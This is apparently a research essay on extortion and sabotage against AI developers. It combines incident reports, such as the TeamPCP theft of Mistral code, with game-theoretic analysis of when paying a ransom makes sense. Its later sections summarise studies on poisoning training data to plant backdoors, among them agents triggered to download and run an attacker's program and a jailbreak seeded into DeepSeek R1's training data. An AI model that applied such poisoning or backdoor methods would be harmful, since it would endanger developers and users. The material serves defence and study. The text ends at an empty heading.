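# Deterring extortion and sabotage threats against AI developers

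## What attackers threaten AI developers with

Companies that build and run AI models have become targets for extortion and sabotage. Attackers threaten to publish a company's code, take its services offline, or tamper with its software and training data unless it pays them or changes its conduct. Most attackers use pseudonyms. A threatened developer has to judge whether the threat is real, and would also like to convince future attackers that making threats isn't worth the effort.

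Mistral AI, a French developer, experienced much of this in May 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted a worm, malware that spreads itself, in TanStack, a popular free collection of packages for building user interfaces. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public catalogues such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and any code in them can run on the programmer's machine. The worm reached a Mistral developer's device, and the attackers then used stolen credentials to publish contaminated versions of Mistral's packages in both catalogues under Mistral's name.

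Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the company's advisory (reference MAI-2026-002), covers ten contaminated versions. The nine on npm did not work because their setup script pointed to a file that didn't exist. The one on PyPI did work, and importing it on a Linux machine started a background process that collected passwords and keys. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the npm versions were available for 188 minutes. By Mistral's times, the PyPI version was available for roughly three hours.

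Members of the hacking group TeamPCP told the site French Breaches, as relayed by Clubic, that they had rushed to copy Mistral's private repositories (the folders in which programmers keep source code) before the company noticed and revoked the access keys. A few days later, an offer appeared on a criminal forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that the seller wanted $25,000 for about 450 repositories, totaling about five gigabytes, would sell to only one buyer, and would publish everything if nobody bought within a week. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the price was negotiable and that Mistral could bid. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* added that the group promised to delete its copy if Mistral paid.

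Mistral confirmed part of this. It told reporters that the attackers had broken into a code management system and briefly contaminated its packages. It denied that they had touched its hosted services, user data or research environments, and a spokesperson said they had reached only non-critical repositories, which is the company's own classification. The spokesperson also acknowledged that the attackers had sent a sample containing code for customer management and billing, and one folder name on the forum list referred to a 2025 tender involving Pfizer. Mistral's advisory covered the packages in detail and reported no impact on its infrastructure but did not mention the repositories, so a customer who read only that document would not have learned of the theft. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that Mistral code was on sale again in September, when the company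 denied a second breach.

### Extortion, sabotage and contamination

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat to cause harm if the target refuses. Sabotage means deliberately disrupting or degrading a system, with or without a demand. Contamination means secretly altering training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or software packages so that whatever people build from them misbehaves. Security researchers call the contamination of training data "poisoning".

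TeamPCP disputes the first label. When it offered GitHub's source code for at least $50,000, also in May, it added, "As always, this is not a ransom" (The Hacker News, 2026). A member who goes by "T" said in an interview, which circulates in machine translation (Yalon, *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*), that the group wanted money fast and that GitHub could bid like anyone else. This argument has some merit, since a thief who sells to the highest bidder treats the victim as one possible buyer among several.

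The Mistral offer, however, added that the files would be released for free a week later if nobody bought them. That release would harm Mistral but not a stranger who had declined to buy. The deadline may also have been meant to hurry buyers who wanted the files to themselves, so it doesn't settle what TeamPCP intended. But from Mistral's side, the offer included the price, harm and date that the definition requires. Other criminals have deliberately used sales this way. In 2024 a gang stole data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake and auctioned some of it in public. An analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Hackers Demand as Much as $5 Million From Snowflake Clients* (2024) saw the auctions as a way to press the victims into paying, and noted that the asking prices were above normal black-market rates.

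Threats also differ in what they endanger, and the difference matters because the damage behaves differently in each case.

The harm from a leak is permanent because nobody can recall a published file, but it is limited to what the files were worth as secrets.

Attackers can threaten availability by causing an outage, and the clean-up after an attack can also disrupt users. CNews reported that the TanStack worm got into two employees' systems at OpenAI, which then replaced its security certificates. Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps, or the apps would stop updating or launching.

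Contamination threatens the integrity of a model or software package, meaning that it may no longer do what its makers think it does. The damage may be in place long before anyone notices. For example, an attacker could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it. A developer that hears of contamination has to find out what is wrong before it can start repairs.

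Data theft at one company can lead to software tampering at another. Thieves broke into Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for other companies, twice in October 2026. On 6 October Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators traced this first theft, of billing data and access keys, to a well-known, financially motivated group. On 24 October intruders got in again through an outside cloud provider and took more customer data. The losses included datasets and model weights, according to Inc. Russia. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, had given Fireworks a key to some of its storage. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reported that this key gave access to records of coding agents at work, which contained live credentials, and that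 those credentials led to a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace.

None of these accounts of the Fireworks thefts includes a ransom demand. Fireworks suspects that the thieves meant to resell access to AI models, according to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, which relayed TechCrunch's reporting. Thieves can make money this way without negotiating with the victim. Google's incident responders, whom Greig cites, have seen hijacked model access run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

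### Who the attackers are

Money is the best-documented motive, and the sums can be small. TeamPCP's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he had earned about $20,000 in total from the group's activities. *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (iTnews) reports police estimates of more than 1,000 potentially compromised organisations and clean-up costs that could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The victims' losses would far exceed the spokesperson's earnings even if he had made ten times what he claimed, so the size of a demand is a poor guide to the harm behind it.

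Some attackers want AI development to stop. Poison Fountain, for example, is a public campaign that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to the crawlers that collect training data. Violence has occurred too. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, prosecutors allege that a man travelled to San Francisco in April 2026 to kill the chief executive of a major AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at a residence and tried to set fire to a related business. His motive is less clear from the two charges, over explosives and an unregistered firearm, because neither depends on it.

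A third motive is advantage for a state or its industry. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice charged a Google engineer with copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly tied to AI companies based in China. The excerpted charge concerns companies and does not establish what any government knew. Such an attacker usually gains most by staying quiet, because a demand would reveal the theft to the developer. It is therefore unlikely to attempt extortion, though it might sabotage a rival.

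Personal grievance can also be a motive. "T" traced his career to a prospective employer in legal hacking work who, he said, had done something very unethical. The employer had no stated link to AI, and "T" also cited money in the same interview. Attackers can have several motives at once. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher who has followed TeamPCP, told KrebsOnSecurity that the group seemed to mix money, disruption, attention and ideology. The group also ran a wiper, malware that erases data, against targets in Iran, which "T" called "more for fun". The attackers didn't ask for payment, so paying them would not have stopped that attack.

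Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with a stated degree of confidence. It is hard for outsiders because a good attack uses somebody else's identity, so the victim's logs show an authorised user. Clubic noted that the infected TanStack packages carried valid certificates of origin because TeamPCP had hijacked the project's own release process. According to David, an attacker in the Fireworks affair used the vendor's genuine credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment at Uber, and Uber's alerts never fired.

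It can be hard for a developer to tell whether a threat comes from an insider or an outsider. Insiders already have authorised access, so an employee who copies a repository to use in a threat may leave the same traces as one doing their job. That employee can send the demand later from an anonymous account, so a ransom note from a hacker forum does not show whether its sender works for the developer. An outsider with a stolen login can also look like staff.

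A lasting pseudonym lets attackers build the reputation they need to be believed without revealing their legal identities. The Mistral listing had no downloadable samples when it was posted. The seller instead told buyers to check the group's earlier attack notes and forum activity.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages attacks by threatening a penalty afterwards. In August 2026, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, as alleged members of TeamPCP. Together they face 14 cybercrime charges, and US prosecutors announced an indictment against one of them. In a statement carried by ThePrint, an FBI official spoke of working to "impose cost on criminal actors".

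It is harder to tell whether this deters anyone else. "T" had said that, weighing the risk against the reward, he thought he should stop soon, which is roughly what deterrence theory predicts. But the spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that he had already handed over to somebody else in March, before the Mistral theft, and that he would accept being caught. The arrests also came more than three months after Mistral's files went on sale.

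Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to gain anything. For example, in July 2026 GitHub responded directly to TeamPCP by changing Dependabot, its tool that fetches new versions of the packages a project relies on, to wait three days before picking up a new version. Mistral's contaminated versions lasted about three hours, so a customer whose updates all went through a three-day delay would never have received them, and the worm would have collected nothing there. The delay works even if GitHub doesn't know who the attacker is, but someone has to spot the bad version within the three days. "T" himself recommended refusing packages below a minimum age. He also said that if companies cancelled their stolen credentials, the group would find another way in.

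### What has happened and what has not

Attackers have stolen a developer's code and threatened to publish it, most clearly in the case of Mistral. They have also contaminated software packages. In March 2026, two months before the Mistral theft, TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a free tool that connects users to more than 100 language models. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the security firm CloudSEK found the attack had collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. In both the Mistral and LiteLLM cases, the contamination was a way to steal credentials. TeamPCP's offer to Mistral concerned the stolen files, and the group did not ask for money to leave the packages alone. None of the incidents above involved a demand for money to keep a developer's service running, although an outage is an obvious threat to make.

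No AI developer appears to have publicly reported a ransom demand based on poisoned training data. The nearest case is from 2025, when a ransomware group called LunaLock broke into Artists&Clients, a marketplace for commissioned art, and demanded at least $50,000. If the site refused, the group would leak its files and submit the artwork to AI companies as training data, according to Maruccia's *Ransomware hackers threaten to feed stolen art to AI companies*. The group was threatening to harm artists who didn't want models to learn from their work, rather than to damage a model.

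The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such demands don't occur, because a company that had received one, and especially one that had paid, would have good reason to keep quiet. Developers do at least treat tampering as possible. After an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets the company hosts.

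Real cases include few figures, so an invented case is useful for working through the decisions a developer faces. Suppose a developer called Larkfield receives an unsigned message. The sender claims to have copied its training code and put poisoned documents into the data for its next model, and demands a payment, R, of $2 million within a week. If Larkfield refuses, the sender will publish the code and won't reveal which documents are poisoned. Larkfield estimates that this would cost it $10 million in lost business and repeated training, a loss we call L. Larkfield also needs two probabilities that it can't get from the message. The chance that the harm follows a refusal is p, and the chance that it follows even after a payment is q.

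## Judging whether a threat would be carried out

The person who wrote to Larkfield wants $2 million. If Larkfield refuses, publishing its code won't get the sender that money, will take some work, and may leave traces for the police. So Larkfield has to ask what the sender would still gain by publishing the code.

Economists study extortion as a game with three moves. The attacker makes a demand, the developer pays or refuses, and after a refusal the attacker carries out the threat or drops it. The developer's best choice depends on what the attacker would do after a refusal, so economists solve the game from the last move backwards. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium if each player's plan is the best available at every stage, including stages the players never reach.

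After a developer refuses a demand, the attacker weighs the benefits of carrying out the threat against the effort and risk of arrest. The benefits might be a reputation that frightens the next victim, money from selling stolen files, or personal satisfaction. If the effort and risk outweigh the benefits, the attacker drops the threat. A developer who knows this refuses, and an attacker who foresees the refusal has no reason to make the demand. If the benefits are greater, the threat is credible, meaning that the attacker has reason to carry it out.

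Larkfield's sender has threatened to publish the code and to keep secret which training documents are poisoned. Publishing the code would destroy its resale value, since few people pay for a file that anyone can download, so a sender with a buyer waiting would rather sell it quietly. The sender loses nothing by staying silent about the documents, so Larkfield can expect silence if it refuses, though it should question whether the poisoned documents exist.

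### When paying is cheaper

A developer can't see the attacker's costs and benefits, so it has to work with probabilities. If it refuses, it suffers the loss L with probability p, for an expected cost of pL. If it pays, it loses the payment R for certain and still suffers L with probability q, for an expected cost of R + qL. Paying is cheaper only if R + qL is less than pL, which gives the rule:

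R < (p − q)L

Paying an extortionist reduces the chance of harm, and the developer should pay no more than that reduction is worth.

The rule applies to a single encounter. It assumes that the harm would be equally bad whether the developer paid or refused, that the developer cares only about its average loss, and that paying is legal and won't attract further demands. The last assumption favors paying, and repeated encounters change the calculation.

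Larkfield first estimated L at $10 million, which covered lost business and repeated training. Its staff then added claims from customers and the cost of delaying the next model, which brought L to $20 million. They put p at 0.3 and q at 0.2. All these numbers are illustrative. The most it is worth paying is (0.3 − 0.2) × $20 million, or $2 million, which is what the sender has demanded. Refusing and paying each have an expected cost of $6 million (for paying, the $2 million payment plus $4 million for the remaining risk). On these figures, Larkfield gains nothing by paying $2 million and would lose by paying more.

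The table shows how the answer changes with the two probabilities while L stays at $20 million.

| p | q | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying $2 million | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | $6 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | $6 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | $8 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | $6 million | $8 million | nothing |

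When p equals q, no payment is worth making, however large L is, because paying doesn't change the risk. If L were $200 million and both probabilities were 0.3, Larkfield would lose $60 million on average if it refused and $62 million if it made the $2 million payment.

A manager under pressure may compare the $2 million demand with a possible loss of $20 million and think it is cheap. Comparing it with the expected loss of $6 million is better but still wrong, because that assumes paying removes the whole risk. The limit is also sensitive to error, because it depends on the difference between two guesses. If Larkfield has set q too low by 0.05, the most worth paying falls from $2 million to $1 million.

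### Why a victim might believe the threat

Classical work on threats concerns how an attacker can be believed when carrying out the threat would hurt the attacker. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished two kinds of threat. In the first, the threatener only tells the other side what it would want to do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will match a competitor's price cut. In the second, the threatener would have no wish to perform the act, either before or after the victim's choice. An attacker making the second kind needs a commitment, a step taken in advance that penalizes a later change of mind or makes it impossible.

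Schelling described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. This gives him a reason to refuse a higher price, and a seller who sees the bet knows it. An attacker can use the same method by arranging to lose something if he doesn't carry out his threat. This works only if he can bind himself and the victim can see that he has. Vague wording in the threat weakens the commitment, because after a refusal the attacker can claim that the conditions for acting never arose.

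Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, focused on what the victim believes. In his game, the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the victim's choice or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat implausible, but it only has to be plausible enough to make the victim comply. Ellsberg listed four ways to achieve this: becoming irrevocably committed to punishing, putting up something that is forfeited if the threat isn't carried out, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

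Even a threat with little plausibility may be enough to justify paying. Under the payment rule, paying is cheaper when p is greater than q + R/L. If Larkfield were sure that a payment would end the matter, q would be zero, and a chance of harm just above one in ten would justify paying $2 million. For a demand of $200,000, a chance just above one in a hundred would be enough. An attacker who is hard to believe can therefore compensate by asking for less.

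Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, gave the kidnapper no way to commit to a threat. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restated his game in full. The kidnapper names a demand, the family offers that amount or less, and the kidnapper releases or kills the hostage. The police then catch the kidnapper with a fixed probability. Killing the hostage forfeits the ransom and carries at least as heavy a punishment as kidnapping alone. A rational kidnapper therefore accepts any offer, however small, and a family sure of this would offer nothing.

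To make the threat work, Selten assumed that the kidnapper might kill the hostage against his own interest. The probability of this is

a × (1 − offer/demand)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. It is highest when the family offers nothing and falls to zero when the family meets the demand in full.

Selten then worked out the kidnapper's best demand, which is the largest one the family would pay in full. Leaving aside the chance of capture, this is a/(1 + a) times the family's loss if the hostage dies. With Larkfield's loss of $20 million and a at 0.3, it is about $4.6 million. The victim would offer only part of a higher demand, and nothing if it exceeded about $8.6 million. The payment rule, with p at 0.3 and q at zero, would allow a payment of up to $6 million. Selten's figure is lower because his victim can offer slightly less than the demand and accept a slightly higher risk, rather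 than having to pay all or nothing.

In Selten's game, better policing makes kidnapping less attractive, but it also raises the kidnapper's best ransom demand. The family gets its money back if the police catch him, so it is willing to pay more. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper kills or releases the hostage. Release is still his best choice if killing the hostage makes capture more likely, but may not be if releasing the hostage does.

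A rational attacker who has almost nothing to lose by carrying out a threat against a software company may do so for even a small benefit. Selten's work on kidnapping doesn't show otherwise, because a kidnapper who kills has far more to fear than a thief who publishes stolen files.

In *Credible threats in extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1997) studied a gang and its potential victims. The gang chooses an investment at the start, and the victims can't be sure what it chose. When there are few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. When there are many, that equilibrium disappears, and all the remaining ones involve extortion and some expected violence. The threat is credible because the gang may already have paid for the means to carry it out.

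The number of victims plausibly matters because an investment too expensive for one extortion can pay for itself over hundreds. This fits TeamPCP, which has many victims, better than someone who has written only to Larkfield. When victims can't tell which gangs are able to retaliate, some will presumably refuse one that is, so a carried-out threat doesn't prove that anyone miscalculated. Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) found in *Extortion* that property destruction can occur in equilibrium, and that gangs may respond to increased police protection by becoming more active.

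### What makes extortion easier or harder

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If they will never meet again and nobody is watching, Alice has no reason to press the button after Bob refuses, since she would lose $500 for nothing. But the payoffs otherwise favour her, because she stands to gain twice what she risks and the button would cost Bob twenty times what it costs her.

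Baumann then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to retaliate, carrying out the threat now costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. The ratio of his loss to hers falls from 20 to 4.4. Larkfield can't retaliate because it can't identify who is threatening it.

Both the attacker and the target have to consider how onlookers will react. Carrying out a threat can make an attacker feared, but it can also make other people unwilling to deal with him. Giving in can invite more threats, so paying may end up costing the target well over the sum demanded.

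The most difficult factor in Baumann's essay is prediction. An attacker has no reason to make a threat if it can predict that the victim will refuse, but a victim has a reason to give in if it can predict that the attacker will follow through. Baumann finds no obvious solution even in the extreme case where two agents can read and simulate each other's source code. The attacker might foresee a refusal and leave the victim alone, but it is just as plausible that the attacker would commit first and the victim, foreseeing that, would give in. Solving the game backwards gives a clear answer only once it is settled who can commit and when.

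### How attackers make themselves believed

A lasting pseudonym gives an attacker a reputation to lose. If a known group sets a public deadline and then does nothing, its next victim will have less reason to pay. Schelling pointed out that this works only if outsiders can learn both the original position and the outcome. The offer of Mistral's files met the first condition because it appeared on a forum under the name of a group with a history. The message to Larkfield is private and unsigned. If the sender does nothing, nobody else will know there was a threat, so no reputation is at stake here.

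Attackers can also carry out part of a threat to make the rest more believable. Schelling observed that a large threat is easier to believe when it is divided into a series of small ones, because the threatener can carry out the first few to show that the rest will follow. He noted that shutting off the utilities removes tenants more easily than threatening to evict them by force. Similarly, an attacker who threatens a long outage can first cause a ten-minute one. This works less well with stolen code, because the attacker can no longer threaten to publish a file that is already public.

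Partial execution works worst for threats to contaminate training data. If the sender identifies one poisoned document, Larkfield can look for others with the same origin or wording. The contamination also couldn't do any real damage until Larkfield had trained and released its next model. Baumann noted that partial execution doesn't help when an attacker can carry out the threat only in the distant future, and that commitment is hard to show in such cases.

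Automatic execution is meant to remove the attacker's choice about whether to carry out the threat. An attacker might claim that a program will publish the files at midnight on Friday unless the money arrives. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver speeding up until he can't stop. The other driver then has the last chance to avoid the crash and must give way.

But an extortionist has to be able to call off the threat if the victim pays. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, in *Commitment and Extortion*, distinguish committing to a fixed action from committing to one that depends on what the other player does. Extortion needs the second kind, since a victim has no reason to pay an attacker who is bound to publish whatever happens. If the sender can cancel the program when Larkfield pays, the sender can probably also cancel it when Larkfield refuses. Larkfield can't inspect a program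 on somebody else's server, or even confirm that it exists, so the claim should raise p only a little.

Preparation can make a threat more credible even without a timer. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) uses meritless lawsuits to show why spending money early matters. A plaintiff who has already paid the lawyer saves less by dropping the case. Similarly, a thief who has already sorted and uploaded the files, and only has to make the page public, saves little effort by backing down.

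An attacker must be both able and willing to carry out a threat, and proof of access removes doubt only about ability. Suppose Larkfield's p of 0.3 comes from a 50% chance that the sender has what the message claims and a 60% chance that a sender who has it would use it after a refusal. Suppose its q of 0.2 comes from the same 50% and a 40% chance that a sender who has it would use it after a payment. A convincing sample would raise the 50% to 100%, making p 0.6 and q 0.4. The most worth paying would double to $4 million, although Larkfield would have learned nothing about the sender's intentions.

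### The Ethereum validator model

Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, described a possible attack that would settle most of these doubts in the attacker's favour. On Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, participants called validators check transactions, and the owner of each validator deposits a stake of 32 ETH, the network's currency. If a validator appears to act maliciously, the network takes part of the stake, which is known as slashing. The immediate penalty is 1/32 of the stake, and further charges follow for about 36 days. A special penalty also grows with the number of other validators slashed around the same time, and it can consume the entire stake if a third of the network is slashed.

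Each validator has a withdrawal key, which the owner can store offline, and a signing key, which has to be in constant use online. A thief with only the signing key can't take the stake, but can use that key to run a second copy of the validator, and the owner can't prevent it. The network penalizes running two copies in order to discourage cheating, so the thief can threaten the owner with that penalty.

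In the version that Bhudia and colleagues call Pay and Exit, the attacker sets a ransom and a deadline and creates a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that transfers money when certain conditions hold. The owner deposits the ransom with the contract and signs to withdraw the validators from the network. If the validators leave without being slashed, the contract pays the attacker. If the attacker slashes them anyway, the contract returns the money to the owner.

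The solution again starts with the last move, when the owner hasn't deposited the ransom and the attacker must decide whether to slash the validators. Doing nothing earns the attacker nothing, so slashing is the better choice only if it is profitable in itself. It might be, because the network pays a reward to whoever reports the misconduct, and the attacker could use another validator to report it. If the expected reward exceeds the attacker's costs, the threat is credible even if the attacker has no reputation for carrying out threats and wouldn't act out of anger.

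If the owner has made the deposit, the attacker receives the ransom only by releasing the validators. He will do so as long as the ransom is larger than the profit from slashing. The owner can then be confident that refusing means losing the penalty, H, and that paying means losing the ransom plus transaction costs, f. The largest ransom worth paying is therefore H − f, which is what the payment rule gives when p = 1 and q = 0.

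The result depends on whether slashing leaves the attacker with a small net gain or a small net loss. The network gives the reward to the first person to report the offence, and Bhudia and colleagues know of no way for an attacker to guarantee being first. They acknowledge that an attacker who would lose anything on balance by slashing has reason to do nothing. They still consider the threat credible, because the costs are probably small and an attacker may want future victims to believe him. This is reasonable, but it relies on the attacker's concern for his reputation, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

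An attacker can prove that they hold a stolen signing key by using it to sign a piece of text that both sides know. The owner then checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature is excellent evidence that the attacker can have the validators slashed, but no evidence that they would want to.

Bhudia and colleagues compare this with a simpler arrangement, Pay or Slash, in which the owner pays and the validators keep running. The attacker still has the key, so the contract can guarantee good behaviour only for a fixed period, after which the attacker can demand more. An owner who understands this should pay no more than H − f across all rounds, and so much less in each. The researchers consider this arrangement worse for both sides, but still expect criminals to try it first because it is the obvious approach. They think inexperienced victims may pay nearly the full amount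 in the first round.

### What carries over to an AI developer

An attacker who has stolen the key a developer uses to sign its software could prove control in the same way, and one who has stolen code can send an unpublished file as proof. There is no equally good proof of contamination. Larkfield's sender could point to a strange document in the training data, but that would show only that the document is there, not that the sender put it there, that there are others, or that a model trained on them would misbehave.

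An AI developer's attacker also can't price the demand as accurately as an attacker threatening a slashing penalty, which follows from published rules and which both sides can therefore estimate closely. Larkfield doubled its own estimate of L after a second look, and the sender knows much less about Larkfield's business.

No network pays a reward for leaking a developer's code, although an attacker may be able to sell it. Suppose Larkfield's sender could get $500,000 for it from a competitor. The sender would then have the same reason to sell whether or not Larkfield paid. In the Ethereum model, the contract solves this problem by making the attacker give up the ransom in order to slash. Larkfield has no such contract, and it would be hard to write one, because a blockchain can record that a validator has left but not that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. Without that protection,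 anything that makes the harm profitable in itself tends to raise both p and q, which makes the threat more credible without making it more worthwhile to pay.

A developer that discovers a stolen credential can cancel it without waiting for anyone's permission. This is an advantage over the owner of a validator, whose validator needs at least 27 hours or so to leave Ethereum, and the attacker can slash it at any point before then. Cancelling the credential doesn't retrieve files the attacker has already copied, but it ends any threat that depends on continued access, and it costs far less than $2 million.

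## Reducing the harm an attacker can threaten

Larkfield can reduce L, the loss it would suffer if the attacker carried out the threat. A payment is worth making only if it is at most (p − q)L. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, each $1 million cut from L lowers that limit by $100,000 and the expected cost of refusing by $300,000. Reducing L also helps against attackers who never make a demand.

### When the hostage is software

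Unlike a kidnapped relative, a deleted database can be replaced if the developer kept a copy. A threat to destroy the database is then only as serious as the time and money it would take to restore it.

Copying helps the attacker when the threat is a leak. A thief who returns a stolen code repository may have kept copies, and the developer cannot verify that he has deleted them all.

A developer may not know whether contamination has happened. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) compares models with ordinary software, in which programmers write the instructions and security tools can flag a changed line. A model learns its behaviour from data, so poisoned documents affect the finished weights without leaving an obvious mark.

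According to Red Hot Cyber's *New blackmail* (2025), LunaLock announced on the Artists&Clients site on 30 August 2025 that it had encrypted all of the marketplace's data. Besides threatening to pass stolen art to AI companies, the group threatened to publish the source code and users' personal information. A timer counted down to the deadline for payment in Bitcoin or Monero.

A good backup would have let Artists&Clients restore its encrypted files, but it could not have stopped LunaLock from publishing the stolen data or giving it away. It was unclear how LunaLock meant to get the drawings into a training set. Red Hot Cyber suggested that the group might post them on an ordinary website and wait for AI companies' crawlers, or upload them to services that train on users' content. Artists&Clients would have had great difficulty checking afterwards whether the group had kept its word. The marketplace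 could have reduced the harm from a leak only in advance, for example by deleting artwork once the customer had received it.

### The attacker's proof problem

A thief who has stolen code gives up almost nothing by sending the developer a file as proof, because the developer already has the file and can't use it to prevent the leak. Someone who claims a theft but won't send a sample therefore seems to be bluffing. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 50% chance that the theft is real, and that a real thief would send a sample nine times out of ten but a bluffer never could. If no sample arrives, the chance that the theft is real falls to about 9%.

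Proof costs far more for someone who has poisoned a model. Naming the trigger would settle the matter, because Larkfield could type it into the model and watch the result. But Larkfield could then block that input, search the training data for it and train the model to ignore it. Naming the altered documents would let Larkfield delete them. A truthful sender thus has good reason to reveal nothing, and silence tells Larkfield little. If only two in ten real poisoners would offer proof, silence lowers the chance that the claim is true from 50% to about 44%. (These figures, like all of Larkfield's, are illustrative.)

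Proof can even reduce what the sender can charge. In the earlier example, a convincing sample doubled the difference between p and q, from 0.1 to 0.2. The sender gains only if Larkfield still faces more than half of its original loss. If L is $20 million and the sample reveals enough for Larkfield to avoid $12 million of it, the most worth paying falls from $2 million to 0.2 × $8 million, or $1.6 million.

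An attacker might try to get around this by sending a transcript of the model misbehaving, with the trigger blanked out. But anyone can fake a transcript, and if the model runs only on Larkfield's servers, producing a real one means entering the trigger there, where the logs may record it. An attacker who planted two unrelated backdoors could do better by revealing one and keeping the other secret. Larkfield would then know that the attacker could poison a model, and repairing the revealed backdoor wouldn't remove the hidden one.

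Liars can exploit the same uncertainty. Writing a false claim takes minutes, while Larkfield might spend $1 million looking for poison that doesn't exist. Paying the sender wouldn't save that money, because any list of documents the sender provided could be incomplete and Larkfield would have to search anyway. The cost of searching therefore doesn't change how much a payment is worth, but it is a good reason to keep records that make searching cheaper.

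### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Larkfield also needs to know whether a small number of planted documents could do damage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training dataset is. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. The paper's team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

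The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

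The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Smaller tests suggested that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share for other behaviours. In one, the researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied with such requests when the trigger appeared. Increasing the clean examples in that test from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

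A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but few customers would suffer serious harm before somebody noticed. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training would survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They said they had not demonstrated a successful attack from beginning to end.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When a backdoored agent encountered the trigger, it was supposed to issue a command that downloaded and ran a program chosen by the attacker.

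The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

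Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

This attack needed far more material than the gibberish one. Hu and colleagues give 2,500 documents as 0.0005% of the training data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. A claim to have planted a few hundred documents is therefore plausible if the threat is to make the model produce gibberish, but much less plausible if the threat is a dependable hidden command. Larkfield still couldn't dismiss the hidden-command threat, because the attack grew stronger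 with model size and nobody knows whether that continues in the much larger models that leading developers sell.

Contamination has also worked outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users get past the model's safety restrictions. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025), a group of American, Australian, British and New Zealand authorities, estimated that about $1,000 would often buy enough control over a public web dataset to poison it, and that in some cases $60 would be enough.

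### What a search can find

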